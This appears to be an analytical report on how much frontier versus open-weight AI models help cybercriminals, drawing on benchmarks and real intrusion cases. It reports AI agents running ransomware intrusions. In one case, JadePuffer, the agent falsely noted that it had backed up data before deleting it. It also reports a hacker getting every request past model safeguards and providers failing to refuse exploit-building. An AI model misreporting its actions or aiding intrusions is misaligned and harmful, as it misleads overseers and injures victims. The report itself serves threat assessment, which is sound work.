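SCMBANKER consisted of short scripts that each did one job. Writing such a script is probably easier than solving most of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, where a model has to navigate a large program that other people wrote. A criminal who wanted similar scripts today would therefore have little need for a frontier model. VoidLink was a much larger program, so PortBench is a more relevant test for it.

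VoidLink's developer must have used a model that existed by early December 2025. About half a year later, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, which CAISI rated level with GPT-5.2 overall, roughly matched the best models the developer could have used. If VoidLink needed a frontier model at all, a criminal relying on open weights would have had to wait about half a year to build something similar.

The wait may have been longer for large programs, since GLM-5.2 did poorly on PortBench compared with Opus 4.6, but CAISI's report has no PortBench score for a model from late 2025. The wait would have been shorter if the developer used an ordinary model rather than the best one available.

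### Large projects

Small differences in reliability can add up over a long project. Suppose a program takes 100 steps, and a single uncorrected mistake ruins it. If a model gets each step right with probability p, its chance of finishing is

p¹⁰⁰

Raising the model's reliability per step from 98% to 99% nearly triples its chance of finishing, from 13% to 37%.

Testing removes most of this advantage. If the author checks every step and has the model redo the failures, the expected number of attempts to finish the program is 100/p, which is about 101 for the better model and 102 for the other. This assumes that the tests catch every mistake and that the model can eventually do every step. A mistake in the overall design may not show up until much later, and a stronger model may be better at avoiding it.

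VoidLink's developer worked in a similar way, with detailed specifications and tests for each stage. When Check Point Research gave the same specifications to a model in the same coding tool, the model began to produce code that resembled the original. The researchers noted that the choice of model still affected the quality and style of the code, but that precise instructions and strict tests limited how far the model could deviate from them. They did not report a comparison of different models, so it is unknown how much the choice of model matters.

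A skilled author can make up for some of a weaker model's faults by writing specifications and judging the results. A beginner who can't do this depends more on the model and should gain more from a better one. But beginners can also rent finished malware, which would make a better model less useful to them.

### Rewriting to avoid detection

Malware sellers have to keep changing their programs as security companies learn to recognise them. Each new version has to do the same job as the old one. The most similar of CAISI's tests is PortBench, which involves rebuilding a program in another language, though that is usually harder than changing it. The large gaps on PortBench are the best evidence that frontier models might have an advantage in this work.

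A frontier model's advantage depends on how much money and work each failed rewrite wastes. Suppose a frontier model produces a working version 80% of the time and an open-weight model 40% of the time. The frontier model then needs 1.25 attempts on average and the open-weight model 2.5. In AISI's tests on hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 cost about 40% as much per task as Claude Opus 4.6. At that price ratio, 2.5 attempts with the open-weight model cost the same as one with the frontier model, which needs 1.25, so the open-weight model would still be slightly cheaper. If a person has to check every version by hand, the frontier model halves that work and may be the better choice.

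A working rewrite is only useful if security software fails to recognise it. Rewriting a program does not change what it has to do. Ransomware, for example, still has to alter many files quickly, so security software that monitors for this behaviour can stop even a new program. A stronger model might also find better ways to hide the behaviour, but none of the documented cases compares how long malware from different models stays undetected.

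Criminals' claims about their own success are weak evidence. ZeroFox (2026) examined a partly AI-written ransomware toolkit and found that its recorded test results did not clearly support the success its documentation claimed. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes several AI-enabled malware tools advertised on criminal forums in 2026, none of which the company's researchers had validated. Some of the offers mainly connected an existing tool to a language model.

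Sophos found that members of the same forums worried AI would reduce demand for hand-written malware and scripts. If they are right, custom malware will become cheaper even for criminals who never use a model, and frontier models will have to compete with that lower price.

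## Breaking into networks with AI agents

Ransomware affiliates and lone hackers used AI agents in real break-ins in 2026. They mostly got in through leaked or default passwords or outdated software, and a good open-weight model can probably exploit these weaknesses too. The frontier lead matters more for moving deeper into a network. In a simulated company with no defenders, the best closed models completed the whole attack in six or seven runs out of ten, while an open-weight model did so in one.

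### The stages of an intrusion

An intruder first needs initial access to the victim's network, which may come through an employee's password, a flaw in an internet-facing machine, or malware that someone opened after a phishing email. The intruder then explores the network to learn which machines exist and which accounts can log in to them. Initial access usually provides only an ordinary account, so the intruder has to gain the privileges of an administrator who controls other machines.

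With those rights, a ransomware affiliate can copy valuable files, delete the backups and encrypt what remains. The last stage is extortion, which requires a ransom note, a way to receive the money and often a negotiation.

Criminals can pay others to carry out some of these stages. BushidoToken (2026), in *Top Ransomware Gangs & AI Pentesting Tools*, writes that leading ransomware affiliates routinely buy access to companies from brokers on underground forums. For these affiliates, a model that can break in on its own saves at most the broker's fee.

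An agent works through the stages in a loop. The model issues a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. A model that is good at every step can still lose track of the plan. It has to remember what it has found, because a password from the third machine may open the twentieth, and it has to give up on routes that lead nowhere and return to ones it has not tried.

### A simulated company network

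"The Last Ones" is a cyber range that tests how well AI agents can break into networks. It simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines in four separate sections. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. Each model gets ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

The open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average. Kimi K3, released a month later, reached step 17, according to UK AISI / CAISI. The most capable US models, all closed, averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models finished it six and seven times.

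Each model had only ten runs, so these completion rates are rough. One success in ten is consistent with a true rate of about 2% to 40%, and six or seven successes with a rate of about 30% to 90%. The gap is probably real, because the average steps differ in the same direction, but its size is uncertain.

The gap was small early in the attack. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model in AISI's comparison, and it kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11. An intruder who needed only the first few steps would have gained little by using Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, instead of GLM-5.2.

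Small differences in reliability at each step lead to large differences in how often a model completes the whole run, as they do in large programs. Suppose all steps are equally hard and one failure ends the run. A model that completes all 32 steps in 10% of runs would then succeed at each step about 93.1% of the time. A model that completes them in 65% of runs, the average for the two best closed models, would succeed at each step about 98.7% of the time.

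| Steps in the attack | Completed at 93.1% per step | Completed at 98.7% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 96% |
| 10 | 49% | 87% |
| 32 | 10% | 65% |

The better model is 1.2 times as likely to finish a three-step attack and 6.5 times as likely to finish the full 32 steps. In reality, some steps are harder than others. If they were all equally hard, a model that finished one run in ten would complete about 12 steps on average, but Kimi K3 reached step 17. It therefore tended to fail later, probably at a few hard steps. A criminal who could do those steps by hand could finish the attack much more often with the same model.

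The results also date from the summer, before the release of GLM-5.3, which may get further on the range. The US models ran without their outer safeguards, as in CAISI's other tests. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attacking the range.

### What the range leaves out

The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive software, and an agent is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company. The designers also built in a path to the end, which a real network may not have. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

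The range therefore leaves out the first stage of an intrusion and the last, extortion, so a model's score on The Last Ones measures only the stages in between.

Defenders could make the lead either more or less valuable. Suppose each action has a 2% chance of alerting someone who shuts the intruder out. An agent that needs 40 actions stays undetected 45% of the time. A weaker agent that needs 100 actions, because of mistakes and retries, stays undetected only 13% of the time. This would add to the advantage the frontier model already has on the range.

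If each action instead has a 10% chance of being detected, the agent that takes 40 actions stays undetected less than 2% of the time, and the other agent almost never does. Neither would then be much use to a criminal. These numbers are invented, and we can't get real ones from the range because it does not count alarms.

### A lone hacker and an attack without a human operator

The criminal with the least apparent skill among the known cases was a young man in Ethiopia. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, summarises a report on him by OALABS Research, which obtained his working files. He used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to hack at least 14 companies in partly automated attacks. He often gave only vague instructions, and the agent looked up the services that a company exposed to the internet, found possible flaws, wrote code to exploit them and collected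 data.

The attacker's own security was so poor that he edited his résumé on the machine he used to launch attacks. The models' safeguards hardly slowed him down. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and he eventually got every request through.

In July 2026 the cloud security firm Sysdig reported an operation with even less human involvement. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, calls it the first documented case in which a language model ran an entire ransomware operation. The agent used a flaw that had been public since the previous year to enter a server for building AI applications. There it collected stored passwords and tried default ones on nearby systems. It then logged in as administrator to its real target, a production database server. Sysdig does not know where the password for that server came from.

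The agent adapted quickly. After one failed login, it worked out the cause and sent a correction within 31 seconds. When a command to delete a database failed, its next attempt addressed the specific cause. Sysdig captured more than 600 distinct pieces of code from the operation. The agent had annotated them with its reasons for choosing each target, which is one reason to think a model wrote them.

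The agent was much worse at extortion. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records with a random key, displayed the key once and never saved it, so even a victim who paid could not get the records back. The ransom note gave a Bitcoin address that appears as an example throughout Bitcoin's documentation, so the model may have repeated it from its training data. But the address also belongs to an active wallet, which the operator may own. The agent wrote in its notes that it had backed up the victim's data before deleting it, but Sysdig found no evidence of a backup.

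The victim suffered the same damage as in a competent attack. The criminal may have earned nothing, because a victim has little reason to pay for a key that no longer exists. A more capable model might have saved the key, but so might a person who read the plan before the agent carried it out. Sysdig could not see how the operator had set up the agent, and the model is unknown.

### Agents with a human in charge

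Established ransomware affiliates have kept more control over their AI agents. SOCRadar's *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware* (2026) describes an operation that served affiliates of two ransomware groups and left its records on open servers. According to The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026), a person wrote the instructions for each victim and reviewed every step, while the agent carried out the intrusion. The records covered 133 sessions with 8,257 messages and an estimated 62 target organisations.

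Once inside, the agent mapped the network, tried to gain administrator access and collected more passwords. It then searched for files, starting with those from executives and the finance, personnel and legal departments, which are useful for extortion. The affiliates also used AI to keep records of their victims, stolen passwords and progress. BushidoToken reports that they used both Claude Opus, a closed model, and Kimi, an open-weight one, so the case does not show whether they needed the closed model.

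Human review makes an agent's weakness at long plans less important, because the reviewer can notice when the agent has gone off course, but it also takes time. If an expert needs 20 hours to attack a network by hand but only four to review an agent's work, the expert can attack five networks in the time that one used to take. A frontier model that needed half as much review would raise this to ten, even if its success rate were no higher.

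An affiliate of another group, Rhysida, used written notes to carry its plan from one AI session to the next. The security firm CloudSEK found the affiliate's server open to the internet in November 2026. IntelFusions' *Rhysida affiliate ran ransomware attacks with an AI agent* (2026) describes files that gave each new session the target, the access the affiliate already had and the rules to follow. One rule barred the agent from testing stolen passwords without approval. Notes like these help any model that loses track of a long job, and should help a weaker model more.

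A case in Britain was harder to interpret. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu reports that an affiliate of the 3AM ransomware group broke into a group of schools and linked their separate account systems to move between them. Researchers at the security firm Bitdefender found that the attacker took 40 to 101 seconds to send each of nine retries, whether the retry changed one detail or the whole command, but took minutes to start a new task.

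Bitdefender thinks a person chose the tasks and a model handled the retries. The commands also contained mistakes typical of a model writing from memory, such as a login method that did not match the product's manual. But the researchers never had access to the attacker's machine, so they could not identify the model or rule out that someone was manually copying text between a chatbot and the victim's network.

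Apart from the program that encrypted the files, the attacker used Windows' own administration tools and a few public ones. Bitdefender found nothing new among them. The hard part was getting many settings right in the correct order, reading the errors and trying again. Today's open-weight models should be able to do a good deal of this, since they are nearly as good as closed models at software repair, which also depends on reading errors and fixing them.

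### What let them in

Researchers have identified at least part of the way in for most of these cases.

| Case | Model | Ways in |
|---|---|---|
| Lone hacker, 14 companies | Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 (closed) | Flaws in services exposed to the internet |
| JadePuffer | Unknown | A flaw public since 2025, then an administrator password of unknown origin |
| INC and The Gentlemen affiliates | Claude Opus (closed) and Kimi (open) | Flaws in remote-access and other internet-facing systems |
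| Rhysida affiliate | Unknown | Leaked passwords, a default password and an unpatched application |

The Rhysida case is the most informative because the server also held a record of the failures. The affiliate scanned hundreds of thousands of British web addresses for one flaw without a confirmed success. The affiliate also had an exploit for another piece of software but never found a target for it, and several rounds of password guessing produced no working login.

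Every confirmed foothold came from a basic security lapse. Some companies had remote-access gateways that accepted passwords from old leaks and did not require a second proof of identity. A forestry company had left the default administrator password on an internal system. The most damaging entry was through a data-analysis application whose users had not installed a fix. From there the affiliate reached other databases, including identity, tax and bank records at a logistics company in Asia.

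A more capable model would not have made a leaked password work better. It might have found a target for one of the failed exploits, or determined sooner that the effort was hopeless. As IntelFusions notes, the agent made it easier to try many routes at once, and an open-weight model can provide much of that benefit.

The Hacker News reports that reused passwords did more than anything else to extend the INC and Gentlemen affiliates' reach once they were inside a network. At one victim, a single password opened the remote-access gateway, the servers, the backups and the system that managed the company's security software.

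The Hacker News' *Aurora Ransomware Operators Use Cursor AI in Attacks Against 10 Targets* (2026) reports that the operators of Aurora ransomware used a commercial coding agent against ten targets, after obtaining passwords or an existing route into the network. The agent therefore started with access, as it does in The Last Ones and when criminals buy access from a broker.

The supply of stolen passwords is large. *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a campaign that took ten days and was mostly paid for by its victims. Clark also notes that an agent costs a criminal almost nothing if it runs on a stolen AI account.

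The defences against these methods predate AI agents. In its advice on Rhysida, CISA (2023), the US government's cybersecurity agency, recommended requiring a second login factor for all services where possible, particularly webmail, remote access and accounts that reach critical systems. It also recommended dividing networks into segments to stop ransomware from spreading. Three years later, when the Rhysida affiliate tried an employee's password at a Brazilian court, the login system requested a second factor.

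The affiliate may have found another way into the court's network. ThreatRoundup's *A Rhysida Affiliate Left Its Whole Playbook on an Open Server* (2026) reports that Rhysida listed the court as a victim in November and that the court confirmed that files had leaked. CloudSEK has high confidence that this affiliate was the most likely source of the breach. Requiring a second factor at login blocks one way in, but an agent can keep trying others with little effort from the attacker.

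### Does routine hacking still need a frontier model?

Uren argued in June 2026 that "straightforward, workaday hacking" does not require a frontier model. The two models the Ethiopian hacker used were no longer at the frontier by then. Uren thought the hacker could easily have automated as much with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on a local machine, and concluded that governments should worry less about restricting models and more about fixing weak security.

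The Last Ones partly supports this. GLM-5.2, which came out the same month Uren was writing, got about as far on the range as Opus 4.5, one of the hacker's two models. A criminal with a large rented server could therefore have run an open-weight model of similar ability.

Qwen 3.6 is a weaker example, because models that run on home computers trail the frontier by about a year and would reach the level of Opus 4.5 around the end of 2026. Uren may have been right about the trend but a few months early about Qwen. Nobody has tested this by repeating the hacker's 14 break-ins with an open-weight model.

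Uren's evidence also concerns two kinds of user. The Ethiopian hacker was a beginner who succeeded with closed models. Uren claims that open-weight models speed up the work of experts, but concedes that criminals cannot simply tell these models to run a fully automated campaign. An expert can correct a model that stalls at a hard step, but a beginner may not even recognise the problem, so the frontier lead could matter more to the hacker than to the experts.

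### Two kinds of victim

Uren's argument and the range results are easier to reconcile when we consider which victims they describe. The hacker could pick any company with a weak service on the internet. If one attack failed, the hacker could try another company, and the count of 14 doesn't include the failures. Such an attacker mostly needs capabilities used early in an intrusion, where open-weight models lag least.

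In The Last Ones, an agent has a single target and must get through its entire network. The target resembles a company with little active security but enough separate systems that one password does not give access to all of them. Frontier models had a large advantage here, with completion rates of 60% and 70% against an open-weight rate of 10%.

A criminal can make up for a low completion rate by attacking more companies of this kind. An open-weight agent that completes 10% of its attacks would have to attack 650 networks to match a frontier agent that attacks 100 and completes 65. At the prices AISI found for range runs with GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus, the 650 attacks would cost about three and a half times as much as the frontier agent's 100. Prices for Kimi K3 and the newest closed models may be quite different.

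The larger cost is probably finding the networks and supervising the runs. Wasting nine out of ten networks is expensive if access is scarce or the criminal has to pay a broker for each company, but it hardly matters if weak networks are plentiful and nobody needs to supervise the agent. The frontier lead therefore matters more to an affiliate who buys access to selected companies than to someone who attacks whatever turns up in a scan.

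### Companies with a security team

Neither the Ethiopian hacker's record nor the range includes a large company with security staff on duty day and night. BushidoToken, who tracks ransomware campaigns, argues that the leading affiliates have mostly avoided autonomous agents because their targets are large companies like this. An agent that behaves unpredictably could expose an intrusion worth millions of dollars, and experienced affiliates already have methods that work.

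BushidoToken also considers current agents better at finding and attacking exposed systems than at working quietly inside a Windows network. Top affiliates buy their access to networks, so the agents are strongest at work that these affiliates do not do. The records of the INC and Gentlemen affiliates suggest similar difficulties, since their attempts to disable the security software that large companies use had mixed results.

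Skilled attackers already work fast. *Who Runs the Ransomware Group ‘The Gentlemen?’* (Krebs, 2026) cites Check Point's finding that the group encrypts entire networks within hours of getting in. An affiliate who can do that by hand would gain less from a faster agent than a beginner would.

The claim that top affiliates stay away from agents has already weakened. On 22 November 2026, BushidoToken named Rhysida among the groups conspicuously absent from the trend. About a week later, CloudSEK published its findings about the Rhysida affiliate. Marchive (2026), in *Ransomware : un affidé Rhysida s'est également mis à l'IA*, notes that a growing number of ransomware brands have affiliates who use AI to conduct attacks.

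Much of that list comes from chance discoveries. The INC, Gentlemen and Rhysida affiliates left servers open, and OALABS saw the Ethiopian hacker's files because someone gave it a copy. People who make such mistakes may also prefer easier victims. A careful affiliate who used a frontier model to move quietly through a well-defended network would be much less likely to appear in a public report, so the known cases are weak evidence that such attacks don't happen.

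### What a better model is worth to an affiliate

Ransomware affiliates can afford frontier models more easily than most other criminals. BushidoToken puts the AI bill of the INC and Gentlemen operation at $23,900, or about $385 for each of the estimated 62 targets. A second INC affiliate spent $4,500, and SOCRadar found that a newer gang called n0n spent more than $7,000.

According to Krebs, The Gentlemen let affiliates keep 90% of each ransom. If a victim paid $100,000 (an invented but modest sum for a company), the affiliate would keep $90,000, almost four times the whole AI bill.

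The expected-return test then favours the better model even if it helps only slightly. Suppose the affiliate spent the entire $23,900 on a frontier model, and an open-weight one would have cost 40% as much, as in AISI's tests. Switching would have saved about $14,300. The frontier model would make up for that extra cost if it raised the share of the 62 targets that paid by about a quarter of a percentage point.

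This calculation counts only the price of the model. Many victims refuse to pay, whichever model broke into their network, and some can restore their files from backups. A model that gets further into the network may persuade more victims to pay if it reaches the backups or finds more damaging files. But if the affiliate already controls the whole network, the ransom depends on how much the victim fears the leak and can afford to pay, and a more capable model does little to increase either.

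## Finding and exploiting software flaws

For a few months in 2026, frontier models could build exploits that open-weight models could not. In a joint UK and US test in July, the most capable closed models used about half of 41 known flaws to take full control of Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the open-weight Kimi K3 did so with none. By October, another open-weight model was turning published Firefox fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Most criminals gain little from either ability, because they mainly attack known flaws that their victims have been slow to fix.

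### From a flaw to a working exploit

A flaw is a mistake in a program, such as code that lets a web page write to memory it should not touch. An attacker who has found a flaw then needs an input that triggers it. Often that input only crashes the program, which can interrupt a service but gives the attacker no files or passwords. To steal anything, the attacker has to gain precise control over what the program reads and writes, and then use that control to run other code.

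Well-defended programs make this last part much harder. A browser, for example, runs each website's code in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits the damage the code can do. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that one serious flaw is usually not enough to compromise Firefox, because attackers generally have to combine several exploits to get through its layers of defence.

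Market prices reflect the difference between finding a flaw and building a working attack. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) cites a broker that reportedly offered up to $3 million for Chrome zero-days in 2024 and $5 million to $7 million for iPhone ones. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the software's maker has a fix. The broker was paying for exclusive, working attacks, and a report of the flaw alone would have been worth far less to it.

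An exploit is also worth less once a fix exists. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) notes that Google pays $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine, even if the flaw is already public. This exploit controls only the engine, so the two prices are for different products, but the gap is still very large.

### Counting crashes and counting control

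Many tests of AI hacking treat a crash as success. Lee and Brumley built ExploitBench to measure how far beyond a crash a model can get. It uses 41 flaws that Google has fixed in V8, the engine that runs the code in web pages in Chrome and several other browsers. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the fix, and has 300 turns to build the most powerful exploit it can.

The test checks for 16 abilities in five tiers:

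- running the flawed code
- triggering the flaw
- gaining limited control inside V8's sandbox
- reaching memory outside that sandbox
- taking over the engine

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) compares full control of V8 to controlling an entire browser tab. A criminal who wants files from elsewhere on the victim's computer usually needs another exploit to get out of the tab.

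In May 2026, Lee and Brumley reported that in a test on 41 software flaws, eight publicly available models routinely reached the flawed code and caused crashes. Only one, GPT-5.5, took full control, through a single flaw and only when it ran in its developer's own coding tool. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use, took full control through 18 of the flaws. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, combined the results of two versions of the test and counted 21 flaws.

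Easier tests did not show this difference. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were hard to tell apart on several benchmarks because both scored near the maximum. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on difficult hacking puzzles, by 71% to 66%, but scored well below it on ExploitBench.

### None against half

| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | open | 21% |
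| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 41% |
| Mythos Preview | closed, restricted | 57% |

CAISI's figures here are the share of all the abilities in the test that each model demonstrated, so a model can score well without ever taking full control. In the later joint test by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. GLM-5.2's score was slightly higher than CAISI had measured before, so differences of a few points between the two sets of results mean little.

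Kimi K3 took full control in none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. Allowing for chance, its true success rate is probably below 9%. Its score was still not far behind that of Opus 4.8 because it earned points for earlier steps, but a criminal cannot make money from those steps without taking full control.

A gap this large can open within two months. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 and Mythos Preview in April. In Cheng and colleagues' runs, Opus 4.6 never took full control of V8, but Mythos Preview did so through about half of the flaws. They also report results from ExploitGym, a test with 898 flaws in a wider range of software. With two hours per flaw and some defences switched off, Opus 4.6 exploited 15 of the flaws as intended and Mythos Preview 157.

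In the summer of 2026, someone who relied on GLM-5.2, which CAISI had rated level with Opus 4.6, was only four months behind the frontier. But in those months, frontier models went from producing almost no working exploits to producing a great many.

CAISI ran the closed models without their outer safeguards, as in its other capability tests. GLM-5.2 needed no such adjustment, and it never refused to continue on the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI used to test safeguards.

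### How GLM-5.3 caught up

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and delayed releasing its weights by two weeks for safety work. According to company results reported by KrASIA, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. This is close to the 57% CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, which was about four months older.

The improvement did not require a larger model. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) explains that Z.ai kept the base model of GLM-5.2 and extended the later stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. If practice alone can more than double a model's score, other developers of open-weight models may be able to catch up in the same way.

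By then Anthropic had a newer frontier model, Mythos 5, which scored 78.0% according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. But on CyberGym, which mainly tests whether a model can reproduce a known flaw by causing a crash, GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5, with 84.5% to 83.8%.

According to KrASIA, Z.ai acknowledged that GLM-5.3 was better at finding and verifying flaws than at exploiting them deeply or carrying out complete operations. However, Pogorelec reports that the model succeeded at some multistage attacks in Irregular's tests.

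### Firefox fixes as a guide for attackers

When programmers fix a flaw in open-source software, the corrected code is often public before users receive it. A skilled reader can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. The time until users install the fix is called the patch window, and a model that reads code quickly can make it much more dangerous.

Anthropic tested how well Mythos Preview could build exploits from software fixes. The model built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox fixes. It also built eight from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, and each of these gave an ordinary user complete control of the system. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that the model crashed Windows through 18 of those 21 flaws, so even a frontier model turned fewer than half of its crashes into complete control. The slowest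 Windows exploit took about 5.7 hours.

In October 2026, Ament, Edelman and Barry reported a similar result with an open-weight model in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. They and their colleagues at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. The model built a working attack for each of the six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each. It had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. A user only had to visit a web page for the attack to read a file from their computer.

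None of the companies that hosted the model refused a request during the experiments. The researchers had described the task as a security exercise, but they consider their actions otherwise indistinguishable from a real attacker's.

The six successes are not fully independent, because all the attacks on the most recent versions also relied on the same unpublished flaw to get past Firefox's other defences. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so later attacks should be harder. The price of $1,000 excludes preparation. In total, the researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including early tests and a realistic environment for the model to work in.

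Spending about the same amount on Chrome produced no successful attack. Ament and colleagues caution that better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. They thought Kimi K3.1 Pro might be stronger at this kind of work, though Moonshot reduced the model's exploit-writing ability before releasing its weights.

### What a browser exploit would earn

A criminal earns nothing from a Firefox exploit until people visit the page that hosts it, and still has to attract them with phishing messages or malicious adverts. Suppose a gang brings 10,000 visitors to its page while a given version of Firefox is current, 3% of them use Firefox, and each set of stolen passwords sells for $10. The exploit then brings in $3,000 and costs $1,000, leaving a profit of $2,000 per version. The gang would need 50 versions, or almost a year of weekly releases, to recover $100,000 of preparation costs.

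These numbers are invented, except for the two costs, and the result depends heavily on the gang's size. With a million visitors, the exploit would bring in $300,000 per version and immediately cover the cost of preparation. Gangs that already run large advertising or phishing campaigns are therefore best placed to use a browser exploit.

If 65% of the 10,000 visitors used Chrome, a working exploit for it would bring in $65,000 instead of $3,000. A frontier model that could break Chrome would therefore give this gang a very valuable lead over one with GLM-5.3. Ament and colleagues did not test a frontier model, so whether any can do this under the same conditions is unknown. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview took over the JavaScript engine, but the results do not show that it could get from there to the victim's files.

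Such a gang could also trick visitors into installing malware themselves, as the criminals behind the Mexican bank fraud did with fake security checks. This works in any browser without an exploit, so the exploit mainly adds victims who would not have fallen for the trick.

### How many breaches begin with a flaw?

Verizon (2026) found that 31% of the data breaches in its annual study began with an exploited software flaw, more than began with stolen passwords for the first time in 19 years. The share had been 20% a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*.

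Mandiant, Google's incident response business, found almost the same share in its own investigations. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) puts it at 32% of intrusions in 2025, compared with 11% for phone-based deception and 6% for phishing emails. But Pesoli and colleagues note that Mandiant's figure was 33% the year before, so Mandiant's cases do not show Verizon's sharp rise. The two firms study different sets of victims, and some of Verizon's increase may come from changes in its sample.

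AI is probably not the main reason for the increase either. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon's researchers attribute the increase more to organisations falling behind on fixes than to attackers' use of AI. Kutscher likewise does not think AI directly caused the breaches in 2025. Both studies use data from before Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, so they can't rule out a larger effect in 2026.

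An attacker doesn't always have to build an exploit to break in through a software flaw. Axios reports that most attacks use known flaws that companies have not yet fixed. For many of these flaws, criminals can copy or buy working code. Most of the break-ins by AI agents described earlier involved flaws in remote-access systems and other services exposed to the internet. Many of these services are easier targets than V8, which Google has hardened for years, so ExploitBench probably exaggerates the frontier lead for this sort of work.

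Ransomware affiliates can avoid using exploits. In Mandiant's ransomware cases, the most common starting point was an earlier break-in by somebody else, at 30%, double the previous year's share. The partners who broke in first often used malicious adverts or tricked people into running a command.

### How fast attackers move

Mandiant estimates that the average time between a fix and the first known attack fell to minus seven days in 2025, meaning that attacks began on average a week before the fix came out. This average can be misleading, because a few very early attacks can lower it a lot. If attackers exploited nine flaws three days after the fix and a tenth 97 days before it, the average would also be minus seven days.

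Espionage groups also account for part of the figure. Kutscher discusses it together with groups that attack network equipment and try to remain unnoticed for months. Pesoli and colleagues report that Google counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, a small number compared with the supply of known flaws.

Ordinary attackers can also be quick once a flaw is public. Digital Today describes two flaws in software tools that attackers exploited, one about 20 hours after disclosure and the other less than 10 hours after. Such attacks don't necessarily involve a frontier model, since some flaws are simple to exploit once described.

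How much a faster exploit is worth depends on how quickly victims install fixes. Suppose half of the remaining vulnerable machines receive the fix every h days. The share still vulnerable after t days is then

2^(−t/h)

The table compares an exploit that takes one day to build with one that takes two weeks, both counted from the day users can install the fix.

| Time to build the exploit | Still vulnerable if h = 2 days | Still vulnerable if h = 30 days |
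|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 71% | 98% |
| 14 days | 0.8% | 72% |

The slower exploit is almost useless when h = 2, which might describe a browser that updates itself, but it still works on nearly three quarters of the machines when h = 30, which might describe company software. A frontier model that builds exploits faster is therefore most useful against software that users update quickly. A criminal who uses a weaker model, or waits for somebody else to publish an exploit, loses much less when attacking organisations that update slowly.

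The formula assumes that patching continues at a steady rate, but some machines never receive the fix, so the criminal loses even less by waiting.

### Criminals who would profit

The extortion group Cl0p used a single zero-day to steal data in an attack that affected more than 2,000 organisations. In late May 2023 it began exploiting a flaw in MOVEit Transfer, a program that organisations use to exchange large files. The program's maker, Progress Software, released a fix within days, but Cl0p had already copied data from many servers. Many of the organisations were affected because a supplier used the program. Cl0p threatened to publish the files rather than encrypting them.

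Cl0p had run similar campaigns against two other file-transfer products, and there is no sign that it needed a language model for any of them. The negotiation firm Coveware estimated in July 2023 that the group might earn $75 million to $100 million from the MOVEit campaign. Most victims refused to pay, but there were so many that a few large payments could be enough to reach that sum.

For a group like this, even a small improvement in finding flaws could justify the price of a frontier model. If a campaign brings in $75 million, raising the chance of finding a suitable flaw by one percentage point is worth $750,000. But MOVEit Transfer was a business application rather than a hardened browser, and today's open-weight models may already be good at finding similar flaws. To be worth its price, the frontier model would have to find a flaw that an open-weight model would miss with the same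 time and money.

Few criminals operate this way. A group needs people who can recognise a valuable flaw, keep it secret, steal from hundreds of networks before the fix arrives and negotiate with the victims. Pesoli and colleagues argue that cheaper discovery of flaws does not automatically make attackers more capable, because stolen passwords, known flaws and deception often achieve the same result for less money.

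Cryptocurrency thieves can use new exploits more directly. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves money by fixed rules, so a flaw in it can let an attacker take the money immediately. Cheng and colleagues tested Anthropic's models on 12 contracts that real attackers had exploited in 2026. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12, and it stole $35 million in a simulation, about $15 million more than the next-best model, Opus 4.7.

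A lead of a few months could be lucrative here, because the first attacker to exploit a contract may empty it before others have a model that can do the same. The simulation included no open-weight models, so it does not measure how far they lag. It also used only contracts known to have a flaw. The models had to find the flaw themselves, but a thief searching live contracts would spend much of the time on ones that have none.

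### The defenders' head start

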